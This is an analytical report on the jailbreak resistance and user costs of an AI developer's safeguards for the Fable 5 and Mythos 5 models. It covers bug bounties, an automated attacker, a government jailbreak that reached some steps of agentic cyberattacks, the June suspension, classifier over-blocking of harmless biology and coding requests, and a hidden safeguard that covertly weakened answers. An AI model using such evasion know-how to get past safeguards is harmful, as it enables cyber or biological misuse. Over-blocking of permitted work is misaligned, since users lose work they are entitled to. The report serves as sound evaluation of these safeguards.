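A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed an attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model has completed the attack on a similar network with basic defences, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. The institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly secured networks once inside. Nobody was actively defending the simulated networks, so a company with an alert security team might fare better.

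Anthropic expected that top experts attacking continuously would need several days to break its classifiers. At launch, it said it aimed to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that the company could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Fable 5 made no progress in the capability tests in blocking mode, but this shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised cyber work. For the adversarial tests, Anthropic wrote tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a system, that were easy enough for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to usually complete. If an attacker failed at these tasks with Fable 5, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than the model's inability.

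### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
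| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, and some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

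At launch, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, nearly all of this work was on Opus 4.8. That model had the same large classifier as Fable 5, but its probe, a first check that uses little compute, read Opus 4.8's activations rather than Fable 5's. The result is therefore good evidence about the large classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5's complete system.

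The hours are also Anthropic's estimate. With 100,000 attempts in about 1,000 hours, participants averaged one every 36 seconds, which means many were probably quick variations on earlier attempts. Participants couldn't automate attacks heavily, because they had no API access, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, though real attackers can do both.

The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. If each submission had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the largest $p$ that would still produce 2,000 straight failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

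$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{2000} = 0.15\%$$

The 2,000 failures make it reasonable to conclude that submissions like these rarely succeed. They are weak evidence about whether a new idea would work, because a submission based on one is not another random draw from the same pool.

The outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK institute developed its own jailbreak and within a few hours was getting answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic had presumably prepared for the public techniques, so the partner's result shows only how well the safeguards hold against known attacks.

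After about two more days, the institute had extended its jailbreak to agentic tasks. The jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it through a whole long task. This work was still under way when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute warned against treating the time taken as a measure of robustness, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks. They might be faster next time, having done this once.

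The automated attacker test gives the best comparison between models because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training as the attacker, and let it rewind or restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The drop must therefore come from the targets and their safeguards.

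The 5% figure probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so they may block this attacker more reliably than an unfamiliar one. On the other hand, many of the tasks were simple, some requiring only that files on a remote server be encrypted, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex, realistic tasks.

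Other testers had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware with established techniques and failed. ALICE, another testing company, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the tasks. Trajectory Labs did get a working Firefox exploit, but its method did not work on other tasks.

Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems fair for a complete attack carried out by an agent, but it is too strong for single answers, which the institute obtained within hours.

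Whether several days of resistance is enough depends on what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. Suppose it costs $c$ to find, earns the attacker $v$ a day, and works for $t$ days before Anthropic notices and closes it. It pays if

$$v\,t > c$$

If five days of expert work cost $10,000 and the jailbreak earned $5,000 a day, the attacker would break even after two days. The red-team results help estimate the attacker's cost, $c$, but are of almost no use for estimating the time to detection, $t$, which depends on the monitoring of stored conversations. Halving $t$ would help as much as doubling $c$, but outsiders have no test of detection comparable to red-teaming.

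### Attacks on the biology safeguards

The public red-team figures for biology predate Fable 5 and concern the older, narrower Constitutional Classifiers. Participants in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts on the second generation produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

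Anthropic also expresses this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any technique it had evaluated. The rate comes from dividing one vulnerability by 198,000 queries, so it depends on how many failed attempts people make. If the red-teamers had sent another 198,000 prompts that had no chance of working, the rate would have halved without making anyone safer. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is more informative.

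A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The model normally scored 74%, but some jailbreaks reduced its score to as little as 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker using one of these might get incorrect chemistry information. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected attackers to find ones that preserved more of the model's ability.

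None of these figures covers the broad biology classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5. The system card has a detailed section on attacks against the cyber safeguards but no equivalent for this classifier. The classifier's breadth should have made it harder to evade at first. Someone can try to get past a narrow classifier by pretending to do medical research, but this doesn't help against one that flags medical research too.

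The disguise became more useful after the August retraining, which cut blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The retrained classifier has to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones that resemble them, so it needs its own red-teaming.

### Why Anthropic widened the biology coverage

Anthropic widened the coverage because it was much less sure than before that its model fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new weapon. It thought the model might already be able to replace them in a few areas.

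Its strongest evidence was the crop-protection exercise, in which two teams of generalists beat every team of specialists. The teams made their plans in 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, and the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The generalists' lead in the first exercise may well have been due to chance. The results better support the more modest conclusion that the model makes up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so neither exercise measured the gap between specialists and generalists without it.

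The other main result came from the test on viral shells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants, and the models had to estimate how likely each one was to assemble properly. Anthropic scored them by

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the model's estimate for a randomly chosen variant that works and $s^{-}$ its estimate for one that doesn't. (Ties count as half.) A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

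At launch, Anthropic emphasised that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this task. But every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat the reference protein model, so that alone can't explain why Fable 5 needed a broader safeguard than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 stood out when the researchers supplied training data from a different type of the virus. These data were easy to misapply, and the earlier models did worse with them than without them, while Mythos 5's performance stayed stable.

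Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. If that's right, it matters more for safety than a higher score would, because a team without a specialist may be unable to tell which data are unreliable. A model that can identify unreliable data provides part of the expertise that CB-2 covers.

The system card also reports evidence of the model's limits. In one trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Red-teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, underestimated how errors add up over many steps, and sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified. Anthropic couldn't test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would have worked.

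Wider coverage was a sensible precaution under this much uncertainty. Anthropic can narrow the classifier again if the model proves less dangerous than feared, but it can't take back help that someone has already used to design a pathogen.

### The June suspension

Fable 5 came out on June 9. Almost immediately, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak and posted what he presented as harmful cyber and chemistry answers, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic denied that the examples proved a real bypass of its core safeguards.

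Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to order Anthropic on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

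The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government may have intended this. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said the government had used export controls because it wanted to block Americans from using the models as well (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

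Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming.

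Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

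Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Her view is only a partial check, because Anthropic chose to show her the report.

Even if the vulnerabilities were trivial, the government had some reason for concern. A method that gets past the safeguards to find an easy bug might also work for a hard one. Running weaker models on the same bugs shows that the known output was harmless, but it doesn't show what else the method could have obtained. Finding that out would require testing the method on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find.

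Anthropic replied that the technique had only reached requests in the safety margin. A jailbreak can do that without reaching the dangerous requests beyond it. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good argument for a wide margin.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with other companies. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is classed as informational and not scored further.

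Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every vulnerability scanner can already detect Log4Shell. Amazon's finding would also rate zero if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Measuring uplift is reasonable, but Anthropic is not a neutral author of the scale, because it has just been through such a dispute.

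The shutdown also affected defenders. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, which they argued would slow the people who find and fix flaws. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which had used the earlier Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

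Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to catch this technique, so the 99% figure is unsurprising and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a technique it had never seen. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities. The classifier catches the request and sends it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify them too, so rerouting the request kept little from the user.

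The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, government experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension.

### Later tests

By September, Anthropic had stopped blocking some of this behaviour. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks exploit development, as well as searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Some of what counted as a bypass in June would have been allowed three months later, so a jailbreak count means little without a list of what the safeguards were supposed to block.

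Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed what Fable 5.1 had provided.

In four of the 11 cases, the testers did end up with a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 provided no uplift. It would be easy to test this expectation directly by giving the weaker model the same tasks, testers and 74 hours, without Fable 5.1, and counting the exploits.

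Other tests of Fable 5.1 found few weaknesses. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the earlier bug bounty, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In a revised version of Anthropic's automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

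Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a much larger test for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They used four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers concluded that the remaining weaknesses were larger than overall figures suggest.

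An overall figure can be misleading in this way because attackers can try each request more than once. The study's ten categories of harm also extend beyond cybersecurity and biology. Fable's special classifiers don't cover every kind of harmful request, so its overall figure reflects the model's general resistance more than the strength of these two safeguards.

Automated tests on this scale also need automated judges, which can misclassify a useless answer as harmful. The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* counted an attempt as a success if at least two of three judge models agreed. A later version, which added Fable 5.1, required at least four of five. The stricter rule should remove some false successes, but it makes the two versions' totals hard to compare.

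Fable 5.2, released in November, also has what Anthropic calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Test results from earlier models may not apply to it, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. Anthropic therefore has to train a new probe for each model, and a jailbreak that failed against the old probe could work against the new one.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

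Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes real cases of people misusing its models. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is what one would expect if the safeguards worked, and unlike bug bounty results, the evidence comes from people with criminal motives.

Other explanations are possible. Fable 5 had been available for only a few months, with an interruption of nearly three weeks, and it cost more than older models that were good enough for many crimes. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Someone with a private jailbreak would try to make each conversation look ordinary, and the better they did this, the less likely Anthropic would be to detect them.

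## What the safeguards cost legitimate users

A classifier that flags more requests stops more attacks, but it also interrupts more legitimate work. Evidence about these interruptions comes from Anthropic's statistics, a few outside benchmark runs and users' complaints, and is more limited than the evidence from attack tests. Anthropic usually publishes how far the rate of interruptions has fallen, not the rate itself.

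### What "under 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a share of sessions, not the share of requests that the classifiers flag, and it is not a false positive rate.

A session can contain one request or hundreds. If every request had the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard, and 5% of sessions triggered one, the chance per request would be 5% if each session had one request, but only about 0.1% if each had 50.

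One flag can also affect many answers. After a fallback in the Claude apps, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus, the weaker model, unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Switching back may trigger the safeguard again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

A false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a classifier flags. Anthropic's figure instead counts sessions, including those in which the classifier correctly flagged an attacker.

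An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them triggered a safeguard, along with 3% of other sessions, the overall rate would be 4.9%. That fits Anthropic's figure, but the model would be useless to biologists.

Whether 5% is too high depends on the alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on new models, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100%. This is a good argument for most users, who gained a better model for nearly all their work. It is weaker for biologists, who gained almost nothing at first and might have preferred a later release with a narrower classifier.

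### Why so many flagged requests are innocent

In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks. The classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. That 0.1% rate is the upper limit Anthropic reports for its distillation safeguard.

$$1{,}000 \times 0.95 = 950 \qquad\qquad 999{,}000 \times 0.001 = 999$$

The classifier flags 950 attacks and 999 legitimate requests, so just over half of the flagged requests are legitimate. Catching every attack would barely change that share, but halving the false positive rate would cut it to about a third.

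How much harm the 999 errors do depends on what the provider does next.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|
| Fallback | Some quality, possibly for the rest of the conversation |
| Refusal | The answer, and perhaps the whole task if a program was waiting for it |
| Ban | All use of the service, including work that no classifier would flag |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared fallback with refusal by running Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, then recalculating the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The classifiers therefore flagged at least 37% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly. Someone asking questions like these loses very little under fallback but would lose many correct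 answers if flagged questions were refused.

Fallback lowers performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to fallback's effect.

Banning an account requires much better evidence than a single flag. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. A provider that banned accounts after one flag would soon lose most of its heavy users. Even if it waited for three flags in a month, it would ban about 8% of honest customers with this usage each month.

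People also disagree about what counts as an error. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A virologist's legitimate question is not a false positive under this definition, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use virology, but the virologist still loses access to the stronger model. The false positive rate can therefore be low even when the classifier blocks a very high share of the legitimate work in a particular profession.

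### Biologists

Biologists were the most affected users at launch, when Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. In June 2026, an outside tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice exam questions through Claude Code, 15 in each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
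| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about what happens to a population of giraffes when the environment favours tall ones. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards.

The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The result for high-school biology is more informative, even with only 15 questions. The classifier blocked all of them, which implies a true block rate of roughly 80% or more for questions of this kind. It blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology. The tester emphasises this difference, but it could easily be due to chance.

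The classifier also affected work outside laboratory science. Mike Famulare models the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Fable 5 was falling back to another model in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with the exam results.

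In August 2026, Anthropic said that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said more narrowly that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be right if such questions made up nearly all the earlier fallbacks, which is likely because far more people ask about symptoms than about viral proteins.

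The improvement therefore mainly helped patients, students and doctors. In August, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. On its help page for Fable 5.2, the company still advises against both uses.

### Security defenders and programmers

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that the instruction "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes both.

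The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions in the exam test, but those were textbook questions, whereas Palmiotti and Suiche were asking for practical work. The cyber classifier may react to tasks more than to concepts, which would be good for students but bad for defenders, who mostly need help with tasks.

Mozilla's experience gives some idea of how much less defenders can find with a weaker model. Its work with Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, as Stokel-Walker notes, while its later work with Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities. This was not a controlled comparison, since the two projects may have differed in effort and in the code they covered. Opus 4.8, the fallback for cyber requests, is also a later model than 4.6.

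Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that Anthropic admitted flagged more routine coding and debugging, which made more trouble for programmers with no interest in security. Many users thought the model had become worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* relays a report that scores on one coding benchmark fell by about 10 points from their June level. That figure is third-hand, so it is better evidence that performance fell than of how much it fell.

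Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 are more reliable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks with no cyber content.

A rough calculation shows how often this must have happened. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, and let $m$ and $o$ be the success rates of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Then

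$$f\,(m-o) = 5.1\%$$

If the safeguards account for the whole gap, they must have intervened on at least 5.1% of the tasks, since $m-o$ cannot exceed 100 percentage points. If Mythos 5.1 was 50 percentage points better on those tasks, the safeguards intervened on about 10% of all tasks.

Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test. Fable 5.1 led it by 3.5 points with the stricter safeguards and would have led by 8.6 without them. The five-point loss therefore removed more than half of the advantage a programmer would have gained on this test by choosing Fable 5.1 over Opus 5.

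Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than the previous ones on Fable 5. Part of the drop came from a decision to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The comparison also appears to be with the July classifier, which was stricter than the one used at launch, so the drop since launch may be smaller. Hypothetically, if the safeguards intervened 10 times per 1,000 sessions at launch, 20 times in July and 8 times in September, interventions would have fallen 60% since July but only 20% since launch.

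*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the latest figure for Fable 5.2, a 55% reduction in blocked requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. Without a starting rate, customers can't work out how often to expect a block. A 55% cut could mean a fall from 2% to 0.9% or from 0.2% to 0.09%. The help page still says to expect "high fallback rates" for cybersecurity work.

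Some customers have responded by relying less on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different models, said the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to do so. His company benefits when customers use several providers, so he is not a neutral source, but the response he describes is natural.

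AI safety researchers can run into the same problem, because they study jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and models' reasoning. Mowshowitz couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card, which discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons at length. Opus 4.8 did "a fine job" instead, and he had not otherwise triggered the classifiers. This is an annoyance for researchers summarising a document, but a more serious problem for those whose experiments require Fable 5 itself, since they can't learn how Fable 5 behaves from Opus's answers.

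### Costs of the distillation defences

Distillation safeguards also cause problems for customers whom no classifier has flagged. Preserved thinking, which rejects altered conversations, breaks some ordinary software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says compaction is probably the most common reason developers have to change their programs. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary so that a long conversation still fits in the model's memory. Inserting reminders into earlier messages and changing the available tools partway through can cause the same problem.

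Anthropic has built replacements for compaction and tool changes, but both are still in beta. On Fable 5.1, the rule applied only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. New businesses therefore had to adapt first. On Fable 5.2, the rule applies to every API account.

A developer who hasn't adapted can set the API to drop the affected reasoning and continue, though Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. The model may then have to redo that reasoning, and the customer would pay for it twice. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so repeating 20,000 tokens would cost 80 cents. An agent that edited its history at every step could incur such a charge many times in one task.

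When a conversation is unaltered, the API can reuse input it has already processed, which is cheaper and faster. This partly compensates developers who update their software, and they may pay less than before. Reasoning from the newest models also works only for the account that created it and linked accounts. This protects private information in a leaked transcript, but people who switch accounts during a Claude Code session get a slower next response that uses more tokens.

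Since September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. The charge applies to requests blocked by the classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but not by the cyber classifier. It is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic says the chosen categories have the lowest false positive rates.

At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens costs less than a cent. A blocked request from an agent carrying 100,000 tokens of documents would cost 80 cents if none of the input was cached, plus the price of the Opus answer if fallback was on. Charging for blocked requests makes sense as a deterrent, since an attacker probing the classifier is blocked far more often than an honest user. But Anthropic's low false positive rate excludes the dual-use biology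 questions that the company intends to block, so a toxicologist with a legitimate question would still have to pay.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also affected independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have put its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

### Whom trusted access helps

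Trusted access can undo much of the harm to professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's, but it came slowly for biologists. In June, Anthropic expected some of them to join within weeks. On September 1, it said it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open applications to scientists soon. At that point, the programme for cyber defenders covered certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos access was still to come.

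At launch, Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a set of American organisations. Defenders elsewhere had to use weaker tools, even though attackers can target software in any country. Stokel-Walker reports Peter Swire's argument that this hurts American security too, because the United States depends on its allies' infrastructure. By November, Anthropic had expanded both verification programmes and was inviting cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos.

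Passing vetting is harder for a student, a freelance bug hunter or a small laboratory in a country where Anthropic has few partners. Anthropic says that both individuals and organisations can qualify, but an individual has less evidence to offer. The people least able to prove that their work is legitimate are therefore likely to remain under the strictest safeguards.

Trusted access helps even less for a programmer whose ordinary debugging triggers the cyber classifier, or for a patient asking about a blood test, because neither has professional security or biology work for Anthropic to verify. Anthropic is trying to reduce such errors on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by considering signals that a customer is trustworthy. This could help people with a long, unremarkable history on the service, but new customers have no such history. Most users affected by these errors need a classifier that makes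 fewer mistakes.

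## Interventions the user is not told about

When a request falls back to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice and can reword the question, complain or apply for trusted access. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not notice. It made Fable 5's own answers to requests about building frontier language models less useful. Anthropic replaced this safeguard within two days.

### What Anthropic announced on June 9

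Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, in a passage it has since rewritten. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. In that version, the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation would be visible, but those for "frontier LLM development" would not, and Fable 5 would keep answering instead of falling back to another model. Some news reports got this wrong. For example, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden version as a switch to a less capable model, which is how the visible safeguards worked.

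The safeguard covered a narrow set of engineering tasks. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to have no effect on the vast majority of coding work.

Anthropic said it intervened because it might otherwise speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks to its own but who lack comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the developers most willing to break them, so Anthropic wanted a technical measure as well.

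It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible, but it could be a large share of the work of the organisations concerned. If they account for a share $s$ of all traffic, and all the affected requests come from them, the safeguard affects this share of their requests:

$$\frac{0.03\%}{s}$$

If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the hidden limit would have applied to 30% of their traffic. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, it would have applied to 3% of theirs. Either way, a laboratory that trains models would have met the limit regularly, and nearly everyone else never would have.

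### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods it might use: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not explain how it applied them, but all three are standard ways of changing a model's behaviour, and each could lower the quality of an answer.

In prompt modification, the provider changes the text that the model reads, either by adding an instruction the user never sees or by editing the user's own words. Suppose an engineer asks how to spread a training run across 4,000 chips. If the provider adds a hidden instruction to keep the answer introductory, Claude would write an accurate overview that leaves out the details the engineer needs. This method is inexpensive and doesn't alter the model, but it is the easiest to expose because Claude might mention the instruction in its answer.

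Steering vectors act on the model's activations, the same lists of numbers that a linear probe reads. The provider adds a fixed list of numbers to them while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on two sets of examples and subtract the average activations:

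$$v = \bar h_{\text{weak}} - \bar h_{\text{strong}}$$

If the strong examples are expert answers about training infrastructure and the weak ones are shallow answers to the same questions, adding $v$ pushes the model towards shallow answers.

Slight steering can greatly reduce a model's chance of success on a long task. Suppose the model favours a good design choice over a bad one by 99 to 1 at some step, and steering reduces the difference between their raw scores by 1. The odds shrink by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, so the model still makes the good choice about 97% of the time. Someone checking that step would rarely see anything wrong. But if a project succeeds only when 50 such choices are all good, its chance of success falls from about 60% to about 25%.

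A larger $\alpha$ weakens the answers more, but if it is too large, the text stops making sense. The vector may also affect more than the provider intended. For example, a vector that makes answers about pretraining shallow could do the same to answers about ordinary data processing.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation, a popular version, the addition to a matrix of weights $W$ is the product of two much thinner matrices:

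$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 128,000, or 0.2% as many. A provider could train this addition on mediocre answers about pretraining and normal answers about everything else, and switch it on only for flagged requests. That should be more precise than a steering vector, but someone has to produce the training examples, and the addition must be retrained for each new model.

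With any of these methods, the user still gets an answer from Fable 5, so a record of which model replied would look normal. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its "detection methods", which implies that a classifier chose which requests would get weakened answers. Any classifier makes mistakes, but users wrongly flagged by this one would not have known to report them.

### The backlash and the reversal

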